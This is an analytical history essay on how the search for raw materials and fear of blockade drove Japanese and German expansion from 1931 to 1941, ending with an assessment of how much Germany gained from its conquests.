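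Fear of the Soviet army may have been a stronger reason than minerals for seizing Manchuria in 1931. Shimizu agrees that the Japanese army had long wanted the minerals, but argues that this fear set off the seizure. In 1929 Soviet troops had routed a Chinese army in northern Manchuria with far better artillery, tanks and aircraft. Japanese planners estimated that Soviet bombers had a range of 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres and expected it to double, which would let them reach Japan from bases on the Siberian coast. Ishiwara wanted to meet a Soviet attack on the mountains and rolling plains along Manchuria's outer borders, where the slopes would help the defenders. This explains why the Kwantung Army insisted on taking all of Manchuria when the government in Tokyo wanted to stop at the south, where the best-known coal and iron mines were.

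On the night of 18 September 1931, Ishiwara and a colleague, Itagaki Seishiro, had a bomb set off on Japan's own railway near the city of Mukden. They blamed the Chinese and sent the army into action. The war minister had heard of the plot and sent a general to stop it, but the general deliberately arrived too late. Commanders in Tokyo disliked the insubordination, but they shared the aim and soon gave way. In 1932 Japan set up Manchukuo.

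The conquest of Manchuria gave Japan a long frontier with the Soviet Union, and both sides sent more troops to it. In late 1935 Japan had 5 divisions, 200 aircraft and 150 tanks in the region, while the Soviet Union had 14 divisions, 950 aircraft and 850 tanks. Some of this build-up might have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union was industrialising fast. But Shimizu treats the arms race as a consequence of the conquest. If he is right, taking Manchuria helped to create the Soviet threat that Ishiwara then set out to counter.

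### The five-year plan of 1937

Ishiwara moved to the General Staff in Tokyo in August 1935 and was shocked at how weak the army was. He wanted to raise its strength on the mainland to 80 per cent of the Soviet forces there. He put the cost at 1.2 to 1.3 billion yen, more than Japan's entire military spending for 1935. Japan could not buy or make that much equipment with the industry it had, so he wanted Manchuria to have heavy industry of its own. *昭和十年代初めにおける国防国策の策定* (Kurono 1999) summarises Ishiwara's strategy as first north, then south. Japan would first check the Soviet Union and push the British out of East Asia, and only then prepare for the decisive war with the United States. The navy objected because it wanted to prepare for the American war at once.

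A research office under an expert on the Soviet five-year plans turned Ishiwara's aims into production targets, and Japanese officials in Manchukuo worked out the details. The resulting plan began in 1937 with a budget of 2.58 billion yuan, when one yuan was worth one yen. More than half was for mining and industry, and planners expected 78 per cent of the total to come from Japan. Takahashi had warned against transferring scarce capital to Manchuria in this way.

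| Manchurian capacity | End of 1936 | Target set in January 1937 | Target set in May 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ingots (tons) | 580,000 | 1.85 million | 3.55 million |
| Pig iron (tons) | 850,000 | 2.53 million | 4.85 million |
| Coal (tons) | 13.6 million | 27.2 million | 34.9 million |
| Oil made from coal (tons) | 14,000 | 800,000 | 1.77 million |
| Shale oil (tons) | 145,000 | 800,000 | 650,000 |
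| Aluminium (tons) | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Motor vehicles | 0 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Aircraft | 0 | 340 | 5,000 |

On 29 May 1937 the army produced a companion plan covering thirteen industries. It called for Japan, Manchukuo and north China to form a single area by 1941 that could supply its own important materials. These aims were not very secret. On 24 June, *Industrial Japan* (1937), in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, reported that the War Ministry wanted to treble Japan's industrial capacity.

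North China was on the list because the cabinet had decided in February that it should be a buffer against the Soviet Union and a source of materials for the arms industry. In April the cabinet named iron and coal. Japanese commanders had been working towards this for some time, and in 1935 they had forced Chinese troops away from the Manchurian border and set up a client government near Beijing. Manchuria had been the buffer for Korea and the source of materials for Japan, but now it seemed to need a buffer and more materials itself.

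Shimizu reports that Ishiwara thought his programme needed at least ten years of peace, but Japan was fighting in China two weeks after the New Zealand newspaper's report.

### How the war in China used up the plan

On 7 July 1937 Japanese and Chinese troops clashed near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing. Ishiwara, now director of operations, argued that Japan should settle the matter locally and send no more troops. China south and west of Beijing was crowded farmland with few of the minerals Japan lacked. A war there would drain men and materials Japan needed for Manchuria and for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

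Ishiwara's opponents also had a military argument. In June, Tojo, then chief of staff of the Kwantung Army, had suggested attacking the Chinese government's forces to secure Japan's rear before the expected war with the Soviet Union. The industrial plan already included the coal and iron of north China. Most leaders also expected the war to be short. As late as September, Foreign Minister Hirota Koki was talking about a quick punitive blow. If he had been right, Ishiwara's objection would have been much weaker, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how long China could resist.

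The army's leaders, along with Hirota and Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro, overruled Ishiwara, who soon lost his post. His own example in 1931 also worked against him, because it had shown ambitious officers in China that a local commander could start a war and be rewarded for it.

Barnhart calls the invasion of China exactly the wrong thing for a country seeking self-sufficiency, because it used up resources Japan already had and antagonised the West. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal's judgment, in the chapter *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, records that spending on the army rose from a little over 500 million yen in 1936 to nearly 2,750 million in 1937. The army grew from 450,000 men to 950,000 during 1937.

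Japan could print yen, but it needed dollars and pounds to buy oil, scrap iron and machine tools, and it could earn those only by exporting to countries outside its own bloc. The war in China also took steel that could have been used to build blast furnaces in Manchuria, and workers who could have made goods for export. In January 1937 people needed a licence to exchange more than 30,000 yen a month for foreign currency. The government took control of all imports in September, and by December it had lowered the exchange limit to 100 yen. In June 1938 it had to cut its plan for allocating materials for the year.

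A month before that cut, planners had nearly tripled the Manchurian plan's investment in mining and industry, from 1.39 to 3.88 billion yuan. They now wanted 5,000 aircraft from a region that had made none in 1936. Because of the war, Japan needed the plan's output more urgently, but the war was also using up the resources required to produce it.

Sato Kenryo, an army officer who had worked at the government's planning board, gave a more favourable account of the war in China. In a speech of March 1942, which the tribunal quotes, he admitted that the army's greatest worry in 1937 had been that the fighting would wreck its five-year plans. He said the army had therefore spent only 40 per cent of its budget on China and 60 per cent on expansion. It had used 20 per cent of its iron and other important materials for the war and 80 per cent for expansion. He claimed that the army's fighting power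 had more than tripled as a result. Sato spoke just after Japan took Singapore, and his figures are rough, but they are a useful check on Barnhart's account. They suggest that Japan could still arm while fighting in China, although the war made it much harder to reach the larger aim of an industrial base that could do without American supplies.

By November 1937 the General Staff wanted to end the war with China and asked Germany to mediate. Foreign Minister Hirota's terms were vague and kept changing, and in January 1938 the cabinet decided to stop dealing with the Chinese government. That government moved inland and fought on, with foreign supplies that came partly through French Indochina and British Burma.

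### Indochina and the American embargoes

In the summer of 1939, Soviet forces heavily defeated the Kwantung Army in a border fight at Nomonhan, on the edge of Mongolia. Shimizu cites the army's chief of operations, who recalled that the army then gave up trying to catch up with Soviet mechanised forces. The following spring Germany defeated France and the Netherlands, whose Asian colonies lay to the south. These events made expansion to the north look harder and expansion to the south easier. In September 1940 Japan moved troops into northern Indochina, which closed one of China's supply routes, and signed an alliance with Germany and Italy.

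Japan's leaders now hoped to make their country self-supporting within what they called the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, a bloc that would include Southeast Asia as well as China and Manchuria. Meanwhile, the United States was restricting the trade on which Japan still depended.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| 26 July 1939 | Gives six months' notice that it will end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan |
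| 26 January 1940 | The treaty lapses, which leaves the United States free to restrict trade |
| 2 July 1940 | A new law lets the president require licences for exports that matter for defence |
| 26 July 1940 | Adds aviation fuel, lubricating oil and the best grade of iron and steel scrap to the licensing list |
| 26 September 1940 | Announces an embargo on all iron and steel scrap, to begin on 16 October |
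| 26 July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets; Britain and the Dutch East Indies take similar steps |
| 1 August 1941 | Bans exports of higher-grade fuels; officials then release no frozen dollars for the rest, and oil sales stop |

The scrap embargo came within days of the move into northern Indochina. According to Barnhart, the war in Europe had made the export controls possible, and their first purpose was to keep strategic goods from Germany, but they hurt Japan most because it was less self-sufficient.

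Japanese planners saw each restriction as confirmation that they needed their own supply, and the obvious source of oil was the Dutch East Indies. Japan first tried to buy the oil, but the talks broke down on 18 June 1941. Four days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which cut off Japan's overland imports from Europe. On 2 July a conference in the emperor's presence approved a move into southern Indochina.

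According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war, Japan moved into southern Indochina to improve its strategic position and threaten the Indies into selling it oil. The general embargo that followed came as a complete surprise to both the high command and the government, and within days of the move Japan had lost nearly all its oil imports. The officers wrote that this "virtually forced" Japan to study plans for war, a claim that leaves out the option of withdrawing.

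### The oil arithmetic of 1941

Three days after the freeze, Japan's leaders received *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) from the Cabinet Planning Board, whose president, Suzuki Teiichi, was an old associate of Nagata's. The report's central claim, which the total-war officers had reached twenty years earlier, was that a country could once win a war from its stockpiles, but final victory now went only to a country whose own production could support a long war. Japan had tried to build such an economy since 1937 and had failed because it depended so heavily on Britain and the United States.

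The board listed how soon Japan would need new supplies. Japan had about four months' worth of first-class crude oil, two and a half months of ordinary gasoline, six weeks of heavy oil, ten days of light oil and two months of nickel. If trade stopped, it would have to seize these materials within those periods. The board divided the map accordingly. Japan, Manchuria and occupied China formed the "self-supporting sphere". The surrounding "first sphere of supply", which Japan would occupy early in a war, consisted of the Philippines, Borneo, the Dutch East Indies, Malaya, Indochina and Thailand.

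The figures made Japan's position look worse than it was, because they left out whatever the army and navy had already received. The paper's own evidence also weakened its case, since even the largest empire anyone was proposing would not have been self-sufficient. With the whole of Southeast Asia, Japan would still have no source of cobalt, platinum, lead, mercury, or good asbestos and mica, and the board saw little hope of making substitutes quickly.

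Leaders met before the emperor again on 6 September, and Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued for a quick decision (Nagano, 1941, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). He said that Japan's oil and other war materials were "being depleted day by day", while the United States was arming so fast that Japan would find it hard to resist by the second half of 1942. If war was coming, it should therefore come soon. Hitler had described a similar window for war in 1937, but the embargo had made Japan's much shorter.

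Nagano expected captured resources to let Japan keep fighting, but he did not promise victory or explain how they would bring it about. He said that Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will, and that even if Japan won a great naval battle, the Americans would probably fight on with their superior industry. Japan wanted above all to avoid a long war. But if it seized the resource areas at the outset, he said, it could hold an "invincible position", and the outcome would then depend on national strength and events elsewhere in the world.

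Suzuki added that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, however strictly the government rationed civilian use. Suzuki (1941) also warned, in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, that war would at first cut Japan's production to about half, mainly because of a shortage of transport. He said that if Japan secured the south in three or four months, some oil, rubber, tin, nickel and aluminium ore would begin to arrive after about six months, and Japan could make full use of them after two years. Under the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October.

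October passed without a settlement. Konoe resigned and Tojo replaced him. On 30 October Suzuki gave the new government an oil forecast for a war beginning in early December. The forecast started from a stock of 8.4 million tons in Japan. This table shows his figures, except for the bottom row, which is the stock plus each year's new oil, minus what was left.

| Millions of tons | First year | Second year | Third year |
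|---|---|---|---|
| New oil expected | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Stock left at the end of the year | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Use that these figures imply | 6.70 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

(The first year's figure looks too high. The planners had perhaps set aside a reserve and left it out of the balance.)

At a rate of 5 million tons a year, the stock in Japan would have lasted about twenty months with no new supply. This seems inconsistent with Suzuki's warning in September that fuel would be gone by the following summer, unless he was again excluding the armed forces' stocks. The new forecast made waiting look dangerous for a different reason. Japan would have only 150,000 tons left at the end of the second year, or eleven days' supply. If it waited until March to attack, it would first use several months' worth of oil, and Suzuki calculated that it would then run short by the middle of the second year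 of war. Aviation fuel would last two to three years.

Japan's plan to get oil from the Indies would work only if everything went to schedule. Japan had to take the oilfields within four or five months, and the army thought that conquering the Indies would take 150 days. Planners also assumed that Japan would lose no more than a million tons of shipping a year and could replace much of it. The oil would have to travel thousands of kilometres by sea, past the fleet of a stronger naval power. In the lecture notes *Origins of the Second World War*, Van Evera sees a contradiction in this plan, because the blockade that made Japanese officers want an independent empire had also shown that a superior navy could cut off supplies to an empire that depended on the sea. Manchuria had fitted that lesson much better than the Indies did, because only a narrow stretch of water separated it from Japan.

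### The decision

On 5 November the leaders agreed to go to war in early December unless negotiations succeeded. One of the two proposals they sent to Washington shows how much oil mattered to them. Japan offered to advance no further in Southeast Asia and to move its troops out of southern Indochina if the United States would sell it oil, help it get materials from the Indies, and stop obstructing a Japanese peace with China. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied with terms that included withdrawal from China and Indochina. The Japanese foreign minister believed the demand to leave China covered Manchuria too, though he said he was not certain.

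Japan might therefore have regained its oil supply by giving up China. Hara Yoshimichi, the president of the emperor's advisory council, rejected this at the final conference on 1 December. He thought a long war would be extremely difficult because Japan could not stockpile enough materials. But he consented to war because he believed any further concession would throw away everything Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894.

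## Was the fear of being cut off from imports well founded?

German and Japanese leaders often confused the worry that their countries couldn't buy enough food and raw materials in peacetime with the worry that an enemy could cut off supplies in a war. The two problems call for different remedies. A country that lacks the money for oil needs to export more or build fewer tanks, but if an enemy can stop its tankers, it needs a stronger navy, a supplier it can reach overland, or better relations with whoever controls the sea.

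### Japan's supplies before 1931

Yasuba (1996), in *Did Japan Ever Suffer From a Shortage of Natural Resources*, doubts that Japan ever had a severe shortage before it seized Manchuria. After Japan opened to Western trade in the 1850s, it exported primary commodities and imported manufactures for several decades, as countries with resources to spare usually do. It became a net importer of natural resources around 1900, but its industry was still mostly light manufacturing, which needed little iron or oil.

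Yasuba thinks military expansion in the 1930s created the shortage. A chapter on Japan in *Resources, Empire & Labour*, excerpted by Republic of Mining, explains the reasoning. Arms production required heavy industry, which needed iron, nickel and oil that Japan mostly had to import. Heavy industry also employs few people for the capital it uses, so the shift away from light industry reduced the demand for labour. That left too many people in the countryside and increased the pressure to emigrate. If Yasuba is right, preparing for conquest made Japan look short of minerals and overcrowded, and both then served as reasons for conquest.

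The chapter accepts much of this for Manchuria in the 1930s and for Southeast Asia after 1941, but finds many flaws in Yasuba's article. Yasuba doesn't explain why Japan began taking overseas territory in the 1890s, when it wanted security, markets and farm products more than minerals. Even after 1931, other pressures pushed Japan to expand, including foreign trade blocs, Chinese hostility to Japanese privileges in China, and the government's use of foreign adventures to keep popular support. The chapter also notes that "natural resources" can mean just minerals and fuel, while "raw materials" includes crops such as cotton. Japan's textile mills ran on imported cotton, so the country could depend heavily on trade without being short of minerals.

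Yasuba believes that a liberal Japan would have prospered from light manufacturing, which assumes that foreigners would have kept buying. In spring 1933 Britain ended several commercial treaties between its colonies and Japan, after lobbying by the Lancashire cotton industry. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) reports that the resulting barriers slowed the recovery of Japan's textile industry. But Britain raised them because a weak yen had made Japanese goods so cheap that they were flooding colonial markets, so although the barriers were a real problem for exporters, they don't show that Japan was unable to sell abroad.

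Japan's industrial growth is also evidence against a severe shortage of raw materials. Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (2018) reports that Japanese industrial output grew by 6.7 per cent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 3 per cent in Britain and 1.2 per cent in the United States. The Depression explains much of the low American figure, and arms orders account for some of the Japanese growth. Still, Japanese industry could hardly have grown that fast if it couldn't get raw materials.

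The claim that Japan needed land for its people is weaker still. The American Historical Association's *What Shall Be Done about Japan after Victory?* (1945) points out that Japan's territory grew fivefold between 1894 and 1932 while the population of the home islands only about doubled, and that few Japanese moved to the new land. The pamphlet was written in the last year of the war, partly to rebut Japanese claims, but more people would probably have emigrated if Japan had desperately needed space.

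### The League of Nations inquiry of 1937

Germany, Italy and Japan called themselves "have-not" powers. They argued that Britain, France and other early arrivals had taken most of the world's colonies, and with them its raw materials. In October 1936 the League of Nations voted to study whether all countries had equal commercial access to raw materials. A committee first met in March 1937, according to the League's *Interim Report* (1937). *League Proposals*, a press report from that month, lists ideas the League's staff had gathered for the committee, including putting colonies under international administration, opening all colonies to every country's trade, and treating all countries equally in colonial markets.

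The committee reported in September. According to its contents list, the League of Nations' *Report of the Committee* (1937) dealt first with complaints about supply, such as export bans, export duties and monopolies, and then with complaints about payment. The United Press Association's *Raw Materials* summarised the verdict as enough for all. According to British Official Wireless's summary, *Colonial Production*, the committee thought the difficulties over payment "vastly transcend in importance" those over supply. It estimated that colonies produced only about 3 per cent of the world's commercially important raw materials. The New Zealand newspaper the Dominion (1937) reported that colonial output mattered only for rubber and tin, though British Official Wireless added palm oil and copra. The committee wanted governments to abolish quotas and exchange control (the rationing of foreign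 currency) and restore trade.

The 3 per cent figure makes colonies look less important than they were. It is colonial output as a share of everything the world produced, including the coal and oil that large countries used at home. Colonial output must have been a larger share of what countries bought from each other. The figure presumably also leaves out self-governing parts of the British Empire, such as Canada and Australia. Colonies also mattered more for some buyers than for others. The Dutch East Indies, for example, supplied 14.6 per cent of Japan's petroleum imports by value in 1940, by Okazaki and Okubo's figures.

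The have-nots could also have reason to want territory because they had difficulty paying for imports, even if nobody refused to sell to them. A German firm buying copper usually needed dollars or pounds, which Germany lacked. A copper-producing colony that used the mark would have solved that problem. But Germany was short of foreign currency partly because it was rearming and had not devalued the mark, and it could have changed either policy much sooner than it could have developed a colony.

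The Spectator's *The Raw Material Problem* (1937) agreed that access to raw materials presented little difficulty. It approved of the committee's rules for equal treatment, but raised the question of how far governments departed from them. The rules were meant for peacetime, and equal export duties would not have protected German imports from a British naval blockade.

### Growth without empires after 1945

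The decades after the Second World War offer a rough test of whether Germany and Japan could live by trade. Both lost their conquests and much of the territory they had held before. West Germany also took in about 8 million Germans from the east, so it had more people per square kilometre than prewar Germany, which Hitler had considered overcrowded. Yet between 1950 and 1973 West German output grew by nearly 6 per cent a year and Japanese output by more than 9 per cent, even though Japan was importing almost all its oil by 1973.

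This is strong evidence against Hitler's view that a large industrial population could not live by exports for long, but weaker evidence about what was possible in 1936. After 1945 the American navy kept the sea lanes open for both countries, the United States gave them aid and a large market for their goods, and governments gradually lowered their tariffs. In the 1930s tariffs were rising, and no friendly navy had promised to protect German or Japanese shipping.

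Japan had relied on a stronger naval power before. In 1902 it became the junior partner in an alliance with Britain, which lasted until the early 1920s, and it defeated Russia while the alliance was in force. Takahashi, the finance minister who wanted an empire that Britain and the United States would tolerate, was recommending something fairly close to what had already worked. Japan got American protection after the war, but it had first given up its conquests, a condition the army would not have accepted in the 1930s.

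### Dependence on imports in wartime

Before 1915 Japanese planners gave little thought to wartime supplies. According to Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War*, they expected wars to be short and neutral countries to supply the belligerents, as neutrals had in every war since 1815. The First World War undermined both assumptions, and by the late 1930s Japan had much to lose from a blockade. These figures, which Bonfatti and O'Rourke take from the historian Alan Milward, are for the eve of the Pacific war.

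| Material | Share of Japanese consumption produced in Japan |
|---|---|
| Steel | 62.2% |
| Aluminium | 40.6% |
| Salt | 31.3% |
| Crude oil | 20.2% |
| Iron ore | 16.7% |
| Nickel and bauxite | None |

The figures for metals overstate Japan's self-sufficiency, because its aluminium came from imported bauxite and its steelworks used large amounts of imported scrap. According to Okazaki and Okubo's trade statistics, Japan imported 55 per cent of its scrap in 1939, and 85 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The United States could therefore stop nearly half of Japan's scrap supply by banning exports, without a naval blockade. It also supplied 77 per cent of Japan's petroleum imports by value in 1940.

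Germany depended heavily or entirely on imports for materials such as bauxite, chromium, copper, nickel, oil and rubber, but it could get some of them overland. In 1940, after its pact with Germany, the Soviet Union supplied 74 per cent of German imports of phosphates, 67 per cent of asbestos and 34 per cent of oil. The British navy could not stop this trade, but Stalin could, and Bonfatti and O'Rourke argue that Hitler wanted to own these resources instead of buying them from an enemy.

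British and Japanese estimates both suggested that cutting off Japan's imports could work, but slowly. Okazaki and Okubo describe two secret British studies of sanctions on Japan. According to the 1932 study, sanctions would have almost no effect without American help. The 1937 study identified oil, iron ore and machine parts as Japan's weak points, but concluded that sanctions would take a year or two to have an effect, even with American help. Japan had large oil reserves, and the war in China didn't use much oil. In 1941, Japanese planners calculated that their oil would run out within two years.

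### Why the weaker side might attack first

In 1941 a rising power attacked a leading one, although theories of war often predict that the leading power will attack first, before the rising one becomes too strong. Bonfatti and O'Rourke built a mathematical model to show how dependence on imports can lead a rising power to attack.

The model has two industrial countries, a leader and a follower, and a resource-rich region that makes no decisions. The two countries combine industrial capacity with raw materials to produce consumer goods or armies. The follower's industry is catching up with the leader's, but its domestic supply of raw materials grows slowly or shrinks, partly because it is moving workers and capital into industry. It therefore imports a growing share of the raw materials it uses.

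In every period, the two countries also have to divide a "pie", which can stand for territory, prestige or anything else they both want. They can negotiate or fight. The winner of a war takes the current pie and all later ones, but the war destroys part of their value. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies combined. Neither side can commit to a future division, so a country that expects to get weaker also expects a worse deal later.

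If trade continues during a war, imports don't affect military strength. The follower's chance of winning then equals its share of the two countries' combined industry. This share rises as the follower catches up, so only the leader might want to attack early.

If the leader can blockade the follower in wartime, the follower has to equip its army from its own raw materials. Its chance of winning is then proportional to:

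**√(follower's industry ÷ leader's industry × follower's own raw materials)**

Better industry still helps, because it makes better weapons from the same steel. But if the supply of raw materials falls fast enough, the follower gets weaker even as its industry catches up. It may then want to fight at once, and the leader may be unable to prevent war through concessions, because it can offer at most all of what the two countries have to divide now.

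Suppose the leader's industry is 100 in both of two periods. The follower's rises from 80 to 90, while its own raw materials fall from 45 to 10. The pie is worth 10 now and 90 later, where "later" stands for all the years to come. A war destroys a tenth of whatever is still to be divided, so the winner gets 90 if they fight now and 81 if they fight later. (This example leaves out the cost of armies and the harm a blockade does to civilians.)

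Under a blockade, the follower's strength depends on the square root of 80 × 45 now, which is 60, and of 90 × 10 later, which is 30. Its chance of winning therefore halves, say from 40 to 20 per cent.

| | Leader cannot blockade | Leader can blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning now | 44% | 40% |
| Follower's chance of winning later | 47% | 20% |
| What it expects from war now | 40.0 | 36.0 |
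| What it expects later if it keeps the peace now | 38.4 | 16.2 |
| What the leader must offer it now, out of 10 | 1.6 | 19.8 |
| Result | Peace | Follower attacks |

A small concession keeps the peace when there is no blockade, but with a blockade the follower would need almost twice the entire current pie to stay at peace, so it attacks. In the full model, harm to civilians can add to the pressure to attack. If a blockade would hurt them much more later than now, the follower may attack even if its chance of winning isn't falling.

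The follower can also attack the resource-rich region. The model assumes that this attack involves no losses, always succeeds, and secures the captured materials against a blockade. In the example, the follower moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand one and no longer needs to fight the leader.

But ending the danger of a blockade can make the leader attack. Suppose the follower's industry is about to grow from 30 to 70. Without a blockade, its chance of winning a war will rise from 23 to 41 per cent. The leader expects a payoff of 69 from fighting now and at most 67 from keeping the peace, so it attacks. Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that a follower may seize the region even when it knows that the leader will attack as a result.

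The leader can sometimes gain by giving up its power to blockade. In the main example, it expects 54 from a war with a blockade and 60 from peace without one. But it is hard to see how Britain or the United States could have convincingly given up this power, because a navy can return to sea, and a government that promises to keep selling oil can change its mind or lose an election.

### How well the model fits

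Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Japan fits their model best. Its industry was catching up, it depended more and more on imports, and the Western powers controlled many of the materials it needed. Japan seized resource-rich territory first and then attacked the Western powers. Germany fits less well, since it was a follower compared with Britain but a leader compared with Russia.

The paper does not claim that its model explains the Second World War. The model has only two players and one thing to fight over. It also treats each country as a single rational decision-maker, but Japan's army and navy disagreed about whom to fight, and Hitler's racial theories were irrational. Wars between leading and rising powers are too rare for a statistical test, so the paper relies on its own interpretation of a few historical cases.

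They also admit that conquering China took considerable resources. It increased Japan's need for Western raw materials, whereas conquest in the model reduces the follower's need for them. They assume that the leader blockades only in wartime, but the United States stopped selling oil to Japan four months before the two countries went to war. The model can explain why Japan feared a cut-off in a future war, but it does not include an embargo meant to make Japan withdraw from China.

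Oil from the Dutch East Indies still had to cross the sea to reach Japan, so it was vulnerable to a blockade, whereas captured materials are safe from one in the model. Conquering the oilfields therefore could not move Japan fully into the left-hand column of the table, and the attack on Southeast Asia was a worse solution than the model implies.

### Expected trade and the threat of sanctions

The political scientist Dale Copeland made a similar argument without the mathematics in a 1996 article and a 2014 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argues that a country's current trade matters less than the trade it expects in future. A country that imports 80 per cent of its oil has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying for twenty years, but a reason to fight if it expects its suppliers to stop selling next year. Bonfatti and O'Rourke say that their contribution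 is to work out where such expectations come from.

Copeland's theory helps to explain why Japan went to war in 1941 and not in the 1920s, when it also depended on foreign oil. It explains the conquest of Manchuria less well, because the total-war officers already wanted Manchuria before the Depression. They were pessimistic because of what they expected to happen in a future war, so several more years of good trade might not have changed their minds.

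The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the threat of sanctions sped up the search for self-sufficiency it was supposed to discourage. In November 1935 the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. They didn't cover oil and failed to stop the conquest, but other governments could see that dozens of countries might act together against an aggressor.

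There is some evidence for this in Japan. Okazaki and Okubo report that, as the war in China grew, a committee of the Planning Board studied the Italian case. Officials thought Japan could limit the damage from sanctions by producing more at home and retaliating against Western property in China. But Japan had feared sanctions before the Italian case. It left the League in 1933 partly because it thought leaving might reduce the risk of sanctions under the League's rules.

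The timing in Germany also fits Mulder's argument, because Hitler wrote his memorandum on autarky in August 1936, a month after the League lifted its sanctions on Italy. But the memorandum rested mainly on other worries, such as the Soviet army and the shortage of foreign currency, and Japanese officers had wanted self-sufficiency since the 1920s. So Mulder's argument can explain why the two countries hurried to become self-sufficient after 1935, but not why they first wanted to.

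### How expansion led to the cut-off

The Western powers were very reluctant to cut off Japan's trade. After the invasion of Manchuria, the permanent members of the League's Council all opposed sanctions, and so did President Hoover. The League's 139-page report on the crisis didn't mention sanctions as a possibility. In 1934 Britain discussed a non-aggression pact with Japan, and British industrialists went to Manchuria to look into investing there. Britain never concluded the pact, partly because its officials worried about offending China and the United States. In 1935 Britain invited Japan to join a loan to China. Japan refused because it saw the loan as an attempt to limit its freedom of action there.

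Even after full-scale war began in China, other countries were slow to restrict trade with Japan. When Japanese forces sank an American gunboat, the *Panay*, in December 1937, President Roosevelt considered an oil embargo and a blockade but decided they might provoke Japan into fighting. In 1938 the League told its members that they could impose sanctions, but none did so on that basis. Some governments restricted exports for their own reasons. Australia banned iron ore exports to Japan in May 1938, and France stopped iron ore exports from Indochina that September. But the United States, Japan's most important supplier, kept selling it oil. Japan spent 254 million yen on imported petroleum in 1939 and 352 million in 1940.

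The broad American embargoes came later, as Japan moved into Indochina and allied with Germany. Okazaki and Okubo call this a self-reinforcing cycle of aggression and sanctions. Bonfatti and O'Rourke quote the historians Hatano and Asada, who describe the "peculiarly circular reasoning" of Japanese planners. To prepare for war with Britain and the United States, Japan would enter Indochina for its raw materials. The United States would respond with an embargo, which would force Japan to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and this would start the war Japan was preparing for.

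American policy helped sustain the cycle. The historian Akio Watanabe, whom Okazaki and Okubo cite, argues that the early half-measures left Japanese leaders unsure what the United States intended. The half-measures also strengthened the hardliners, who thought Japan could survive sanctions for a while and then become self-sufficient by taking Southeast Asia. The measures were too weak to stop Japan, but each one made dependence on American goods look more dangerous. Britain's secret study had warned in 1932 that sanctions might set Japan on a collision course with the countries imposing them.

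Japan was much more likely to lose its imports if it kept expanding than if it stopped. The United States cut off its oil in 1941, and Roosevelt would not restore it unless Japan withdrew from China. In the Japanese planners' defence, one could argue that they had to prepare for what the United States was able to do, whatever it intended at the time. No American promise could have completely removed the danger of a cut-off. The planners were right that Japan would be vulnerable in a war with the United States, but they had much less reason to think that such a war was coming whatever Japan did.

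It is fair to call Japan's fear self-fulfilling, at least from 1937 onwards. Before that, suppliers were willing to sell, and Japan's imports were limited mainly by how much it could earn abroad. The war in China increased Japan's need for imports and gave its suppliers a reason to stop selling.

The historian David Kaiser also uses the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for Hitler's belief that Germany needed an empire. He argues that Hitler rearmed in order to conquer, then found that he could continue rearming only by conquering. His argument fits Germany's shortage of foreign currency, which rearmament had made worse, but it fits the blockade less well. Hitler was planning to take land by force long before Britain began its blockade in September 1939, after he had invaded Poland. He was right that Britain could stop Germany's overseas trade in a war, but the danger was so pressing because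 he intended to start a war.

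## How much did Germany gain from the countries it conquered?

Germany gained a lot from the industrial countries it conquered in western and central Europe, and much less from the Soviet territories that Hitler had wanted most. Historians measure these gains in marks and percentages of output, but Germany obtained them by forcing people to work, leaving them hungry and, in the east, killing millions of them.

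### Liberman's case that conquest can pay

Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* that industrial countries can be profitable to conquer, because the more developed a country is, the more ways an occupier has to coerce its people and the more reason they have to collaborate. A steelworker, for example, needs wages and a ration card, and an occupier can withhold both, whereas a peasant can hide grain and live on it. Liberman wrote the book against the common liberal view that modern nationalism makes conquest unprofitable because conquered people won't work for an invader.

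Liberman studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Germany's western conquests of 1940, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can make an industrial society produce, while one who holds back from using force meets mass opposition and gets little. Alex Danchev, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, quotes Liberman's judgement that western Europeans under German rule "appeared willing to collaborate indefinitely".

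Liberman's main measure is the net extraction rate, which is what a conqueror takes from an occupied economy, less occupation costs, as a share of that economy's prewar output. If a country produced 100 units a year before the war, and Germany took 40 a year and spent 7 on occupying it, the rate would be 33 per cent. If Liberman had used current output instead, a conqueror could have raised its rate by letting the occupied economy shrink.

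Germany took an average of 33 per cent of the output of the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Norway, Denmark and the Czech lands between each country's surrender and March 1944. The share ranged from 19 per cent in Denmark to 44 per cent in Belgium and the Netherlands. Germany put 52 per cent of its own prewar output into the war between 1940 and 1943. Captured output was therefore worth about 63 per cent as much to the German war effort as German output (33 ÷ 52). This implies a transfer discount, or loss of value to the new owner, of about 37 per cent. Comparing the captured economies with Britain or the United States instead of Germany gives a different discount.

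| Country used for comparison | Share of prewar output it put into the war | Implied discount on Germany's conquests |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940–43 | 50% | 34% |
| Germany, 1940–43 | 52% | 37% |
| United States, 1942–43 | 67% | 51% |

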